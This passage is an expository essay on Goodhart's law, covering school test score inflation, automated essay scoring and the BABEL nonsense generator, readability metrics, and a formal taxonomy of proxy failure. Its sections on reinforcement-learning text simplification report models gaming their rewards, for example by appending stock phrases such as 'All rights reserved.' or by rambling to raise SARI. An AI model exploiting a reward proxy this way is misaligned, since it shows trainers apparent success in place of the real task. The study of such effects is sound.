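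This is the strongest evidence that accountability can produce real learning. NAEP was not the test schools had to pass, so coaching for the state test is unlikely to explain the effect. The effect is also large enough to matter. For comparison, Klein and colleagues cite a benefit of about 0.25 in third-grade reading from smaller classes in Tennessee.

The estimate depends on the two groups of states being comparable, and other policies could have affected them differently. Education Next's *What Can NAEP Tell Us About How Much U.S. Children Are Learning?* points out that NAEP measures how much students know but not why their scores change. It also notes that by 2017 national fourth-grade scores had been flat for a decade, so any benefit from the law did not lead to steady growth. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that testing only inflates scores. Part of a rise in state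 scores can be real learning even when the rest is inflation.

### Auditing a test

Klein and colleagues recommend audit testing, in which a state periodically gives students a different test to check the results of its regular one. A state can also add audit items to the regular test. These are questions on the same curriculum that avoid the test's usual wording and formats. Suppose the share of correct answers rises from 50 to 70 percent on the familiar questions but only from 50 to 55 percent on the audit items. If the two sets started out equally difficult and students have had no practice with the audit items, about 15 of the 20 points are probably score inflation.

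An audit test works only while schools have no reason to prepare for it. If a state starts giving bonuses for audit results, teachers will look for patterns in those questions too. Campbell made a similar point about the Chicago census. An audit will also make real gains look inflated if its questions are unusually hard or cover topics outside the curriculum.

Making the main test less predictable would reduce score inflation. If the 40 tested skills came from a different part of the course each year, the teacher in the example could no longer leave out the other 60. But a state needs to compare one year's results with the next. The Shanker Institute's *So Many Purposes, So Few Tests* explains that this often means repeating some questions, which teachers can then use to guide their lessons. Texas partly avoided the problem by linking its tests through trial questions that it did not release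 or count towards students' scores. Teachers could not learn these questions from published papers, but the rest of the test still looked much the same every year.

Klein and colleagues also suggest judging students and schools with different tests. Judging a student requires a complete score, but a school's result can come from a sample of students who each answer different questions, as in NAEP. Such a test can cover much more of the subject in the same time, and outside staff can run it, as Phelps would want. It would provide little information about any individual child, and results for small schools would still be very uncertain.

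*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a chapter in the fifth edition of *Educational Measurement*, a standard handbook, lists score inflation, coaching and cheating among the common unintended consequences of judging schools by test scores. It also lists triage, which usually means concentrating on students close to the pass mark and neglecting the rest. Ho and Polikoff argue that evidence from a test's low-stakes use can't justify using it for accountability, so designers should consider from the start how people will use the scores. The Navy's readability formula had the same problem once contracts depended on it.

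Ho and Polikoff call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because governments and the public now use its results to judge states. This doesn't undermine the older comparisons, but it is a reason not to assume NAEP will always be immune. The pandemic interrupted testing in 2020, and when accountability returned, policies differed more from state to state than before. These differences make it harder to generalise about American schools, but they may eventually let researchers compare how different kinds of pressure affect the same subjects.

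## Writing scored by computer programs

Essay tests are harder to drill for than multiple-choice tests. Education Week (1995) reported that American educators, fed up with multiple-choice testing, were moving towards essays. But essays take a long time to mark, and markers often disagree. Large testing programmes usually had two people rate each essay, and their marks had a correlation of only about 0.50 or 0.60. A program that counts words and commas is much cheaper and can run without breaks. But it also gives students a reason to write in ways that raise the counts, as readability formulas did for manual writers.

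### Page's essay grader

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and published an account of it in 1966. He coined two words to distinguish what teachers value in an essay from what a computer can count. A "trin" is the goal, an intrinsic quality that human judges value, such as apt choice of words. A "prox" is the proxy, something the computer measures to approximate a trin, such as the share of words that are not on a list of common ones. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes Page's reasoning that a good choice of words will probably go with "a less common vocabulary".

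*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes how Page fitted the first version of his grading program. He had at least four teachers judge the overall quality of each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted 30 features. Page then used regression to find the weights that best predicted the teachers' marks. The weights in the Navy's readability formula were later found by regression too.

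The two regressions predicted different things, however. Kincaid and colleagues tested whether sailors could understand a passage, while Page had only teachers' opinions of an essay. His program's scores were therefore a proxy for the teachers' marks, which were themselves a proxy for good writing. If the teachers shared an undue preference for long words, the program's weights would reflect it.

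| Feature | Correlation with teachers' marks | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Number of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Length of essay in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 | −0.13 |

Essay length had the largest of the 30 weights, 0.32. If two essays were alike on every other measure but one was a standard deviation longer, the program would predict a mark 0.32 standard deviations higher for the longer one.

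Average sentence length had almost no relation to the marks, but it was one of the students' most consistent habits. Its correlation between two essays the same student wrote about a month apart was 0.63. Lucius Sherman had noticed the same consistency in published authors. A feature can be stable, easy to count and useful for predicting how hard a manual is to read without indicating how good an essay is.

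Together the 30 features had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' marks. Page also fitted the weights to one set of essays, used them to mark 138 essays by other students, and compared the computer with four human judges. The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61. He printed them in a table and challenged readers to guess which judge was the computer.

Critics told Page that a computer might grade spelling and punctuation but would fail to recognise originality. He responded by asking 32 English teachers to rate another 256 essays on five traits, so that each essay received eight ratings per trait. The same 30 counts predicted the ratings for creativity with a correlation of 0.71, slightly better than the 0.69 for mechanics. None of the counts measures originality, but they probably predicted creativity because inventive students also tended to use longer and more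 varied words. This works as long as students don't know what the program counts, but a student who does can raise the score by memorising long words, without having any ideas.

Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order. A student could have shuffled the words within each sentence and received nearly the same mark. Page later put the project aside because students still wrote by hand and someone had to type every essay before the computer could score it.

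### Why longer essays get higher marks

By the 1990s students were writing on computers, and companies were selling essay graders. Perelman names three main products in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. The best documented of the three is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for admission to American graduate schools.

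Perelman, who directed university writing programmes for thirty years and is a persistent critic of machine scoring, argues that e-rater still follows Page's method. It scores vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words. By his account, it scores organisation by the number of sections in an essay, which are roughly its paragraphs, and development by their average length. But multiplying those two numbers just gives the length of the essay, regardless of its content.

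Longer essays get higher marks from human graders for some legitimate reasons. A student who knows more about a subject can give more examples, and one who writes easily will write more in the time allowed. In 2013 Paul Deane defended e-rater's use of length on similar grounds, arguing that a student who can produce long paragraphs quickly has more attention left for the argument and the reader.

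Perelman replies that much of the evidence for this comes from schoolchildren who had 12 or 15 minutes to write, and that later studies were mostly about handwriting and spelling. GRE candidates type, so their e-rater scores may partly reflect how well they type. Even if Deane is right, his argument applies to students who write more because they are fluent, so it doesn't justify rewarding a student who adds another 150 words by rephrasing the introduction.

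Favoring length can also lower the scores of good short writing. Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of automated scoring, ran the Gettysburg Address through several early grading programs, and the 271-word speech received only 2s and 3s. But Lincoln wasn't answering an exam question, and a human marker following the exam's instructions might not have given him full marks either.

On ordinary essays, e-rater did well by the usual standard, which is agreement with human readers. Burstein and Chodorow, in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, report that it agreed with them about 92 percent of the time, as often as the readers agreed with each other. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring GREB GRE CBT*, compared e-rater's scores and human scores with evidence from outside the test. The correlations were modest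 but reasonably similar for both.

A program's scores can closely match those of human markers while giving little weight to what an essay says. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a study of Criterion, a classroom program based on e-rater, in which content accounted for only 1 to 6 percent of the variation in scores. Students with good arguments usually also write fluent, fairly long essays with a wide vocabulary, so the program can rank them correctly without assessing the arguments. But its scores will match human ones only as long as those qualities keep occurring together.

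### Nonsense with a top mark

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS researchers invited people to try to fool the e-rater scoring program. They reported ways it might mark essays inaccurately if it were the only marker in a high-stakes test. A later summary, *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), adds that newer versions flag essays like those the challengers wrote.

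In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, automated the trick with a program called the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It turns one to three keywords into an essay that is mostly grammatical but meaningless. One begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." The team met once a week and finished the program in four weeks, partly because the grading programs were much less sophisticated than they had expected.

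They designed BABEL largely around ETS's published description of e-rater. Perelman then paid to submit 38 of its essays to an official GRE practice site, where e-rater marked them on a scale from 1 to 6. None got less than 4, and 16 got a 6. *BABEL Generator* also mentions an essay outside the 38 that got a 0, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

BABEL's essays were normally about 500 words long, so Perelman made longer ones by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. Fourteen of the 16 essays with top marks had between 950 and 999 words. This suggests that length mattered a great deal, although Perelman does not say in his article how many of the other 22 essays were just as long.

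BABEL's essays also got high marks from three other graders. Curmudgucation (2014), an education blog, reports that one gave an essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6, with strong marks for "focus and meaning". The essay contained the sentence "Humankind will always subjugate privateness."

These results show that an essay can get a high mark from e-rater without meaning anything, but they don't show how much an ordinary student could gain by imitating BABEL. An ETS study from the same year found only a modest gain from swapping common words for longer, rarer ones. Perelman objects that the study replaced only 5 percent of the words. BABEL filled whole essays with rare words, and many of the essays were very long. Few students could write that way from memory in 30 minutes.

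### Detecting nonsense and adding a human marker

ETS already had warnings, called advisories, for essays that might mislead e-rater because they repeat themselves, copy the question, go off topic or have an unusual length or structure. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes another advisory, which ETS researchers developed for BABEL essays. A patent that ETS obtained in 2023 (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023) describes training a classifier on computer-generated nonsense essays and essays that people had written in good faith.

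Perelman says detecting BABEL essays solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam hall. Students can still pad their paragraphs and memorise rare words, and a detector for BABEL's style is unlikely to catch either. He also notes that the newer e-rater flagged the nonsense but still gave it respectable marks. The table shows his summary of those marks. Cahill and colleagues did not name the tests, so he partly inferred the first column.

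| Probable test | Marks for BABEL essays from the newer e-rater, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| GRE, arguing a position | Mostly 4, the rest 3 |
| GRE, analysing an argument | Mostly 3, the rest 4 |
| Exam for new teachers | About three quarters got 5 |
| English as a foreign language, arguing a position | Mostly 4, down from 5 |
| English as a foreign language, comparing two sources | Almost all 5 |

The flag is separate from the mark. If someone reads every flagged essay, the 5 that e-rater would have given it matters less. But the marks suggest that ETS had added a way to recognise one source of nonsense without making the scoring much more sensitive to meaning.

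Its other safeguard is to pair the program with a person. According to the ETS rules that Perelman quotes, a trained reader and e-rater each mark a GRE essay. If the two marks are close, the essay's score is their average. If not, a second person marks the essay, and the score is the average of the two human marks.

Pairing e-rater with a human reader is more likely to stop nonsense than mild padding. If the reader gives a BABEL essay a 1 and e-rater gives it a 6, a second reader will probably also give it a 1, and e-rater's mark no longer counts. But if the reader gives a padded essay the 3 it deserves and e-rater gives it a 4, the rules may treat the one-point difference as close agreement. The result is then 3.5, so the student keeps half of what the padding gained.

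Results from real candidates suggest that this milder problem exists. In 2012, ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. One of their explanations was that coaching schools there had students memorise large chunks of well-written text. E-rater gives such text credit for grammar and structure, even when a person may notice that it doesn't quite fit the question.

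Coaching may not be the whole explanation. Perelman notes that Criterion finds only about 40 percent of mistakes with articles such as "a" and "the", so e-rater may be missing errors that human raters penalise. E-rater gave African American candidates lower marks than human raters did, perhaps because it is much better at spotting non-standard verb forms. Both scoring errors can occur without any candidate gaming the test.

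Human markers are harder to coach for, but the same tricks can fool them. In 1983 Kenneth Bruffee described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which students had repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Connectives help readers when they express a real connection, but these students had apparently learned to insert them without one. The readers noticed because they saw the whole batch. Any one of the essays might have seemed well organised on its own.

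Language models have since made it easy to produce essays that are fluent, long and on topic. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) examined essays from several popular models and found limitations in how e-rater scores them. It recommends adding features that capture deeper thinking. A nonsense detector can't catch these essays, because they make sense. Deane's defence of length also fails if a model did the writing, since 600 fluent words are then not evidence of the student's fluency.

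### Why two scores missed the full stops

Researchers who build programs to simplify text need to score thousands of rewritten sentences, and they can't ask people to read them all after every change to a program. Many have used the Flesch-Kincaid grade together with a measure called SARI, which compares each output with the original sentence and with a simplification written by a person.

When Tanprasert and Kauchak added full stops at random to the output of the program Dress-Ls, its grade fell from 5.0 to 1.4, but its SARI score, on which higher is better, fell only from 0.363 to 0.361. The grade dropped because it counts every full stop, even a random one, as the end of a sentence.

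SARI missed it for a different reason. It compares the words, and sequences of up to four words, that the program added, kept or deleted with the person's choices, then averages the scores for the three operations. In the breakdown that Tanprasert and Kauchak give, Dress-Ls scored about 0.03 for additions, 0.07 for what it kept and 0.98 for deletions, so about nine tenths of its total came from deletions. Adding a full stop deletes no words, so the deletion score barely changed, and the other two scores were already too low to fall much.

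BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, was more sensitive. It measures the share of the output's words and short sequences that also appear in the person's version. Adding a full stop breaks any sequence that runs across it. The boiler instruction has 21 sequences of four words, and the two added full stops break six of them. For Dress-Ls, the share of four-word sequences that matched the person's version fell from 13.8 to 10.0 percent, and BLEU fell from 0.237 to 0.195, below a rival program's 0.212. BLEU would therefore have made an added full stop in every sentence detectable, but it hardly changed when only a tenth of the sentences had one.

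A program can also get a good grade by leaving words out. Hybrid had the best grade of the three leading programs before any doctoring, and it split no sentences. It cut the average sentence from 23.1 words to 12.4 by deleting words, and its BLEU score was only 0.108. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend replacing the grade with separate figures for sentence length, syllables per word and the share of sentences split. These would make it easier to see where an improvement came from, though people could still game the results.

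### Training a program on a readability score

Tanprasert and Kauchak decided where to put the full stops in their experiment. A program trained with a readability score as its reward can find such shortcuts by itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many versions of a text, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This process optimizes the score far more heavily than a writer does when checking a draft in Word.

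In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) used this method to make scientific abstracts easier for people without a college degree. They started with Gemma-2B, a small language model already trained on about 3,000 abstracts paired with their authors' plain-language summaries. The summaries averaged grade 18.1 on the Automated Readability Index, only slightly below the abstracts' 18.9, and their words were if anything slightly harder. A model that only imitates such examples will tend to shorten sentences and keep the jargon.

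Wang and colleagues first used the index as the reward. The index combines sentence length with the number of letters per word, and each word removed from the average sentence lowers the score by half a grade. Training was highly unstable. In early experiments, the model often compressed an abstract too much, sometimes into a single sentence. In later runs, the writing improved and then quickly deteriorated, so the researchers kept a version of the model from just before the decline. That version still used many technical terms.

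They then replaced the index with two separate rewards, one for familiar words and one for short sentences. They measured a word's familiarity as the natural logarithm of its count per billion words of English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, so "big" is about 90 times as common. In the version with the lowest grade, familiarity had a weight of 4.0 and sentence length a weight of 0.2. Raising average familiarity by 0.1 therefore increased the total reward as much as cutting two words from the average sentence.

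| Training | Readability index, grade | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Words per sentence | Word familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 15.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| Readability index as reward | 12.6 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Familiarity weighted 4.0, length 0.05 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| Familiarity weighted 4.0, length 0.2 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 17.7 | 12.4 |

The model trained on the index and the best of the other models, which was trained on separate rewards, reached nearly the same grade in different ways. Rewarding the index cut the average sentence by 4.2 words, which accounts for about 2.1 of the 2.9 grades gained. With the separate rewards, shorter sentences account for only about 1.5 of the 3.0 grades gained, and easier words account for most of the rest. This model used about 99 words from a list of basic English for every 100 words not on the list, compared with 84 for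 the model trained on the index.

Even with the better rewards, the models began to end some abstracts with stock phrases such as "All rights reserved.", which improved the score by shortening the average sentence. If an abstract has five sentences of 20 words each, adding this phrase lowers the average to about 17 words and the index by 1.4 grades, though the rest of the text is unchanged. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight on sentence length to 0.5, such endings appeared within the first few hundred rounds of training.

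The researchers also penalized the model for moving too far from its starting point. Without this penalty, they explain, it might earn a high reward for familiarity by repeating a common word like "is". The penalty slowed the drift towards nonsense but didn't remove the stock endings, which are short and grammatical.

Almost all the evidence that the method succeeded comes from formulas. Its main result, an improvement of about six school grades from postgraduate to high-school level, was measured with the readability index. On the Flesch-Kincaid formula, the same output scored 14.0, which Wang and colleagues classify as college level. The gain in word familiarity is also less impressive because the training rewarded familiarity. The list of basic words provides a more independent check, although common words are likely to score well on both measures.

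Three of the researchers also judged the language, completeness and accuracy of ten rewritten abstracts. They found no invented facts, but some cases were hard to decide. One original said that zinc stops a sensor in a cell from moving outward, and the rewritten version said that it "prevents the channel's parts from moving". Someone without specialist knowledge can't tell whether leaving out "outward" makes the statement false. Wang and colleagues did not report testing whether people without a degree understood the new abstracts better. Their emphasis on words was sensible, because simpler words helped some of the Navy's weaker readers and shorter sentences did not, but it still needs that test.

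### What newer programs reward

Some recent work still uses SARI, with extra rules to keep models from exploiting its flaws. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion chose it for *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) because Catalan has no good measure that works without a human-written simplification for comparison. Their model often failed to stop writing, and they noticed that the extra text often raised its SARI score. The extra text lowered the score for deletions but gave the model more chances to match words in the human version.

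They therefore reduced the reward whenever an output was more than five words longer than the person's version, and deducted half a point on a 0-to-1 scale when the model just copied the original. If the person wrote 20 words and the model wrote 30, the reward shrank to about 14 percent of what it would have been. Almost half of the outputs triggered the length penalty at the start of training, and at most 5 percent did by the end.

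After the model trained on English examples, its SARI score on one set of Catalan texts rose from 43.3 to 44.5 out of 100. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues acknowledge that SARI does not match human judgement well, and the result comes from a single training run. The penalties stopped the rambling, but a gain of 1.2 points on the measure used in training is weak evidence that anyone would find the texts easier to read.

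Other researchers have stopped rewarding short sentences. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, trained a model to rewrite texts for language learners in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Their main reward is the share of an output's content words that a learner at the chosen level should know, according to lists with almost 44,000 words in all. They also instruct the model to keep the same number of sentences. When they gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2, a much larger model, only 45 percent of the content words in its output were suitable for beginners in English.

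A model could raise this share by leaving out every difficult idea, so a second reward depends on whether the new version keeps the meaning. A separate program matches each original sentence with up to four sentences of the new version and judges whether each implies the other. The pair scores 1 if both implications hold, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. This could catch the problem with the schoolbook passage about trees. The original, in which a tree heals its wounds by growing bark, implies both of the shorter sentences. But the shorter sentences don't imply that the new bark heals the wounds, so an accurate program would give the pair only 0.5.

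For their third reward, Jeong and colleagues had another language model score how natural the rewritten text sounded, from 0 to 100. This is automated essay scoring again, but with a scorer that can take word order into account. They expected the model in training to find ways to raise this score, so they prompted the scoring model to penalise repetitive, formulaic phrasing heavily. They also deducted a little for copying difficult words from the original.

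Each reward makes shortcuts to the others less effective. Copying the original preserves the meaning but does not improve the vocabulary, while a string of easy words improves the vocabulary but fails the check on meaning. Jeong and colleagues report that their small model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 on suitable vocabulary while keeping the texts accurate and fluent. Its lead on vocabulary is unsurprising, since it was trained on that measure and the larger models were not. To mark naturalness in the final evaluation, they sensibly used different language models from the one used in training, although one came from the same family.

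*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakova and Sorokin, 2026) describes a model trained to simplify text to a chosen level of difficulty instead of the lowest possible one. CEFR is a European scale of language ability that runs from A1 for beginners to C2. The model writes up to seven versions of a text, and a scoring program estimates the level of each. Training then favours a version that suits the chosen level over one that does not. At A2 and B1, a text can fail by being too easy as well as too hard, so the model has less to gain from simplifying without limit. At A1, a text fails only if it is too hard, so the training lacks this safeguard against oversimplifying.

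The scoring program imitates another program, and its estimates on test texts were off by half a level on average. Mustakova and Sorokin used it both to choose the training examples and to grade the results, and by its estimates the best model hit the right level 87 percent of the time. If the scorer consistently rates some kind of difficult Russian as easy, the model may learn to write that way, and the scorer will count the results as successes.

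For that reason, their human check of 60 texts is more informative, though small. One annotator compared each text's grammar with official standards for learners and found that 75 percent matched the intended level. That is lower than the scoring program's 87 percent, but the figures are not directly comparable because the program judged overall difficulty, not just grammar. Three native speakers rated how natural the texts were and how well they kept the original meaning, and gave especially high ratings at A2 and B1. Native speakers can judge whether a sentence sounds right, but they can't easily tell what would confuse a beginner.

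## Regressional and adversarial forms compared

An essay grader that overrates long essays makes some mistakes even if no student knows how it works, and different ones once coaching schools teach students to pad their essays. People cite Goodhart's law for both, but the two kinds respond differently to pressure.

In a December 2017 blog post, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed "(at least) four different mechanisms" for Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He announced a more detailed version, written with David Manheim's help, in MIRI's *New paper* (2018).

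In the formal version, a regulator wants a high value of some goal but can see only a measure of it, so the regulator accepts every case that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the selection pressure. This selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal forms. The causal form also requires the regulator to change something, and the adversarial form requires another agent.

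The extremal form occurs when optimizing a proxy pushes it outside the range where anyone has checked it. The Flesch-Kincaid formula rates text as easier to read as its sentences get shorter, however short they already are. A manual written entirely in one-word, one-syllable sentences would get a grade of −3.4, but it would be hard to follow.

The Navy's shortened passages, an example of the causal form, did not significantly improve recruits' understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of change metric manipulation because the regulator sets the measure directly without changing its usual causes, such as a careful writer.

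*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that the regressional form doesn't resemble what the original law was about. The second complaint is fair, since Goodhart's law was about control, and an editor who picks the best of several finished drafts isn't controlling anything. But the regressional form is still worth working out, because it shows how far a winner will fall short of its score when nobody has cheated.

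### The best of a hundred honest drafts

Suppose an editor has 100 drafts of the boiler instruction and gives each a score for clarity, where higher is better:

proxy = goal + error

The goal is how clear the draft really is. Assume that the goal and the error are independent and that both follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft with a goal value of 2 is then clearer than about 98 percent of drafts.

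If a draft scores 3, how clear should the editor expect it to be? The goal and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so the editor has no reason to credit one with more of the 3 points than the other. The expected value of each must be 1.5. In general:

expected goal = proxy ÷ 2

The share is a half only because the goal and the error vary equally. In general, it is the variance of the goal (its standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 and the goal's were still 1, only a fifth of the score would come from the goal.

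The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average. The winning draft's score is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5, and its goal value is about half that, or 1.8.

| Number of drafts | Winner's proxy | Winner's goal | Goal of the clearest draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
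| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

With 10,000 drafts instead of 100, the winner is much clearer, even though the gap between its score and its actual clarity grows from about 1.8 to 2.7. The wider gap therefore doesn't mean that the measure is failing. In both cases, the editor gets about 71 percent of the clarity that a perfect measure would have found. The only reason to stop is the work of producing more drafts, since another 9,900 improve the winner by less than one standard deviation.

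The correlation between score and clarity does collapse here, as the definition of a Goodhart effect requires, but slowly. It falls from 0.71 among all drafts to 0.30 among the top 1 percent and 0.22 among the top one in 10,000. Selecting by score produced good finalists, but the score is a poor guide to which of them is clearest. A measure can therefore keep improving the result while losing most of its correlation with the goal.

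### What a correction can fix

An editor who knows that half of each score is error can halve the scores. This simple Bayesian correction moves each score towards the average for drafts in general, and moves less reliable scores further. The winner's 3.5 becomes 1.8, and the editor is no longer disappointed on average.

Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the same draft wins. The correction affects the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one reader gives draft A a 3, while four readers give draft B an average of 2. Averaging four independent readings cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25, so the editor should keep four fifths of B's score and half of A's. B's expected goal is 1.6 and A's is 1.5, so B is the better choice despite its lower score. The weighted averages that Kane and Staiger recommended for school rankings work in much the same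 way.

But the editor can't find the clearest draft by correcting the scores if they don't contain that information. The gap between a goal of 1.8 and one of 2.5 comes from using an imperfect measure, and the editor can narrow it only by measuring better. The editor also has to know how much the goal and the error vary. The scores alone aren't enough to work this out, so the editor needs a set of drafts that someone has tested on readers. If the writers of those drafts had no reason to care about the score, the correction will be reliable only as long as later writers don't care about it either.

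### Ten writers who cheat

Now suppose that ten of the 100 writers, chosen at random, find a trick that adds 4 points to their score without making their draft clearer. The best of their ten drafts would score about 2.2 without the trick, so it scores about 6.2 with it, while the best of the other 90 drafts scores about 3.5. One of the ten wins about 199 times out of 200.

The winner's expected goal value is half of the 2.2 points it scored without gaming, or about 1.1. An editor who halves the full score of 6.2 will expect 3.1, so the Bayesian correction that worked for ungamed drafts is now far too small. Still, 1.1 is well above average, because the ten gamed drafts all gained the same 4 points and the editor in effect picked the best of ten drafts instead of the best of 100.

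Writers with poor drafts have the most reason to cheat, since they are unlikely to win honestly. If the ten weakest writers use the trick, one of them wins about two contests in three, with a goal of about −1.6. An honest draft wins the rest, but the average goal of the winners across all contests is about −0.3, so the editor would do better to choose a draft at random. If the trick were worth 6 points, the weakest writers would win almost every time.

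| Contest among 100 drafts | Winner's average goal |
|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 1.8 |
| Ten random writers add 4 points | 1.1 |
| The editor ignores the scores and draws lots | 0 |
| The ten weakest writers add 4 points | −0.3 |
| The ten weakest writers add 6 points | −1.5 |

In the last case, collecting more drafts can't solve the problem. If the editor has 10,000 drafts and the weakest thousand writers each add 6 points, one of those writers will still nearly always win, with a goal no higher than about −1.3. In the honest contest, the same increase in the number of drafts raised the winner's goal from 1.8 to 2.7.

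Taking more readings also helps much less when people cheat. If the editor averages four independent readings of each draft, the honest winner's goal value rises from 1.8 to 2.2, because the random errors partly cancel. The 4 points added by cheating appear in every reading, so averaging doesn't remove them. Scoring a draft again is therefore a useful test, because a high score will usually fall if it came from luck but not if it came from exploiting a flaw in the formula.

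These figures depend on how many people cheat, how much they gain and how good they are. If all 100 writers added 4 points, the ranking would not change, and the editor would lose only an accurate idea of the winner's quality. Gaming does the most damage when it is uneven, especially when the people who do it are the ones the measure was meant to screen out.

### An agent who selects first

An agent can also take advantage of a measure without adding anything to a score. Manheim and Garrabrant show this in their model of Campbell's law, in which the regulator uses the measure

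regulator's measure = regulator's goal + X

where X is the error. The agent sees what the regulator has chosen and then selects cases by a measure of its own:

agent's measure = agent's goal × X

Suppose the agent is a contractor who wants to save time and has two manuals to offer. The contractor's measure multiplies the hours saved on a manual, compared with the average, by the error in its score. One manual took an hour less than average to write and gets a score 3 points too high, so its measure is 1 × 3 = 3. The other took an hour longer than average and gets a score 3 points too low, so its measure is −1 × −3, which is also 3. The contractor submits both. The Navy keeps manuals with high scores, which favours the quick one and so helps the contractor save time.

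Across all possible manuals, the contractor's measure is uncorrelated with time saved if the error is independent of time saved and averages zero. Manheim and Garrabrant allow the error any average, but the correlation is zero only if the average is zero. Once the Navy rejects manuals with low scores, most of the remaining errors are positive, so manuals that rate high on the contractor's measure tend to save a lot of time. The Navy's own formula would produce the same scores, so checking them for tampering would find nothing.

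Manheim and Garrabrant treat failures caused by rewards separately and call them cobra effects. When a regulator pays for a high score, the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and there were supposedly more cobras at the end than at the beginning.

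The history behind the cobra effect is doubtful. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "supposed situation" and keep the name partly because it is popular. The story helps explain how rewards can backfire, but it shouldn't count as evidence that they do.

In their model, the agent finds a cause of the measure that the regulator overlooked because it had never varied before. If nobody bred cobras before the reward, the number of dead cobras would have been a reasonable guide to how much hunting people had done. Similarly, nobody had split sentences in the Navy's test passages to improve their grades, so the regression could not show how doing so would affect a reader.

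### How often large errors occur

In the honest contest, stricter selection always helped, but only because the errors followed a normal curve. If very large errors are more common than under a normal curve, stricter selection can stop helping or even reverse the earlier gains.

Suppose half of the drafts are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a goal value of 0. Each draft's score is its goal value plus an error, and the editor accepts every draft that scores above a threshold. A good draft can pass with an error one point smaller than a bad draft needs. How much this favors good drafts depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

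For some distributions of measurement error, raising the threshold doesn't change how much more likely a good draft is to pass than a bad one. If good drafts are one point better than bad ones, and the chance of an error at least a given size halves with each extra point, a good draft is twice as likely to pass. If good and bad drafts are also equally common, two thirds of the accepted drafts are good, whether the threshold is 2 or 100.

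Now suppose the error is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds some larger number *x* is 1 in *x*³. At a threshold of 2, every good draft passes but only one bad draft in eight does. At a threshold of 11, one good draft in 1,000 passes and one bad draft in 1,331. The editor now accepts almost as many bad drafts as good ones, because any draft needs a very large error to pass at this threshold, and a good draft's extra point barely improves its chances.

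| How the errors are distributed | Good drafts among those accepted, threshold 2 | Threshold 11 | Threshold 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 87 percent | Almost all | Almost all |
| Chance halves with each point | 67 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Chance of exceeding *x* is 1 in *x*³ | 89 percent | 57 percent | 51 percent |

The errors in the last row have a heavy tail, so large values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. At a threshold of 2, this row looks slightly better than the one with normal errors, so an editor who had tried only mild selection would have no warning of what happens at higher thresholds.

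In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average goal of the selected cases rises as selection gets stronger, then levels off. With power-law errors, like those in the last row, it rises and then falls back to the average of all cases.

They also considered goals that themselves follow a power law. If a few manuals are vastly better than the rest, and large errors in the measure are rarer than such manuals, a very high score almost always belongs to one of those manuals. As people select more strictly on the measure, it becomes more accurate, and the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases rises towards 1. This is the opposite of what Goodhart's law predicts.

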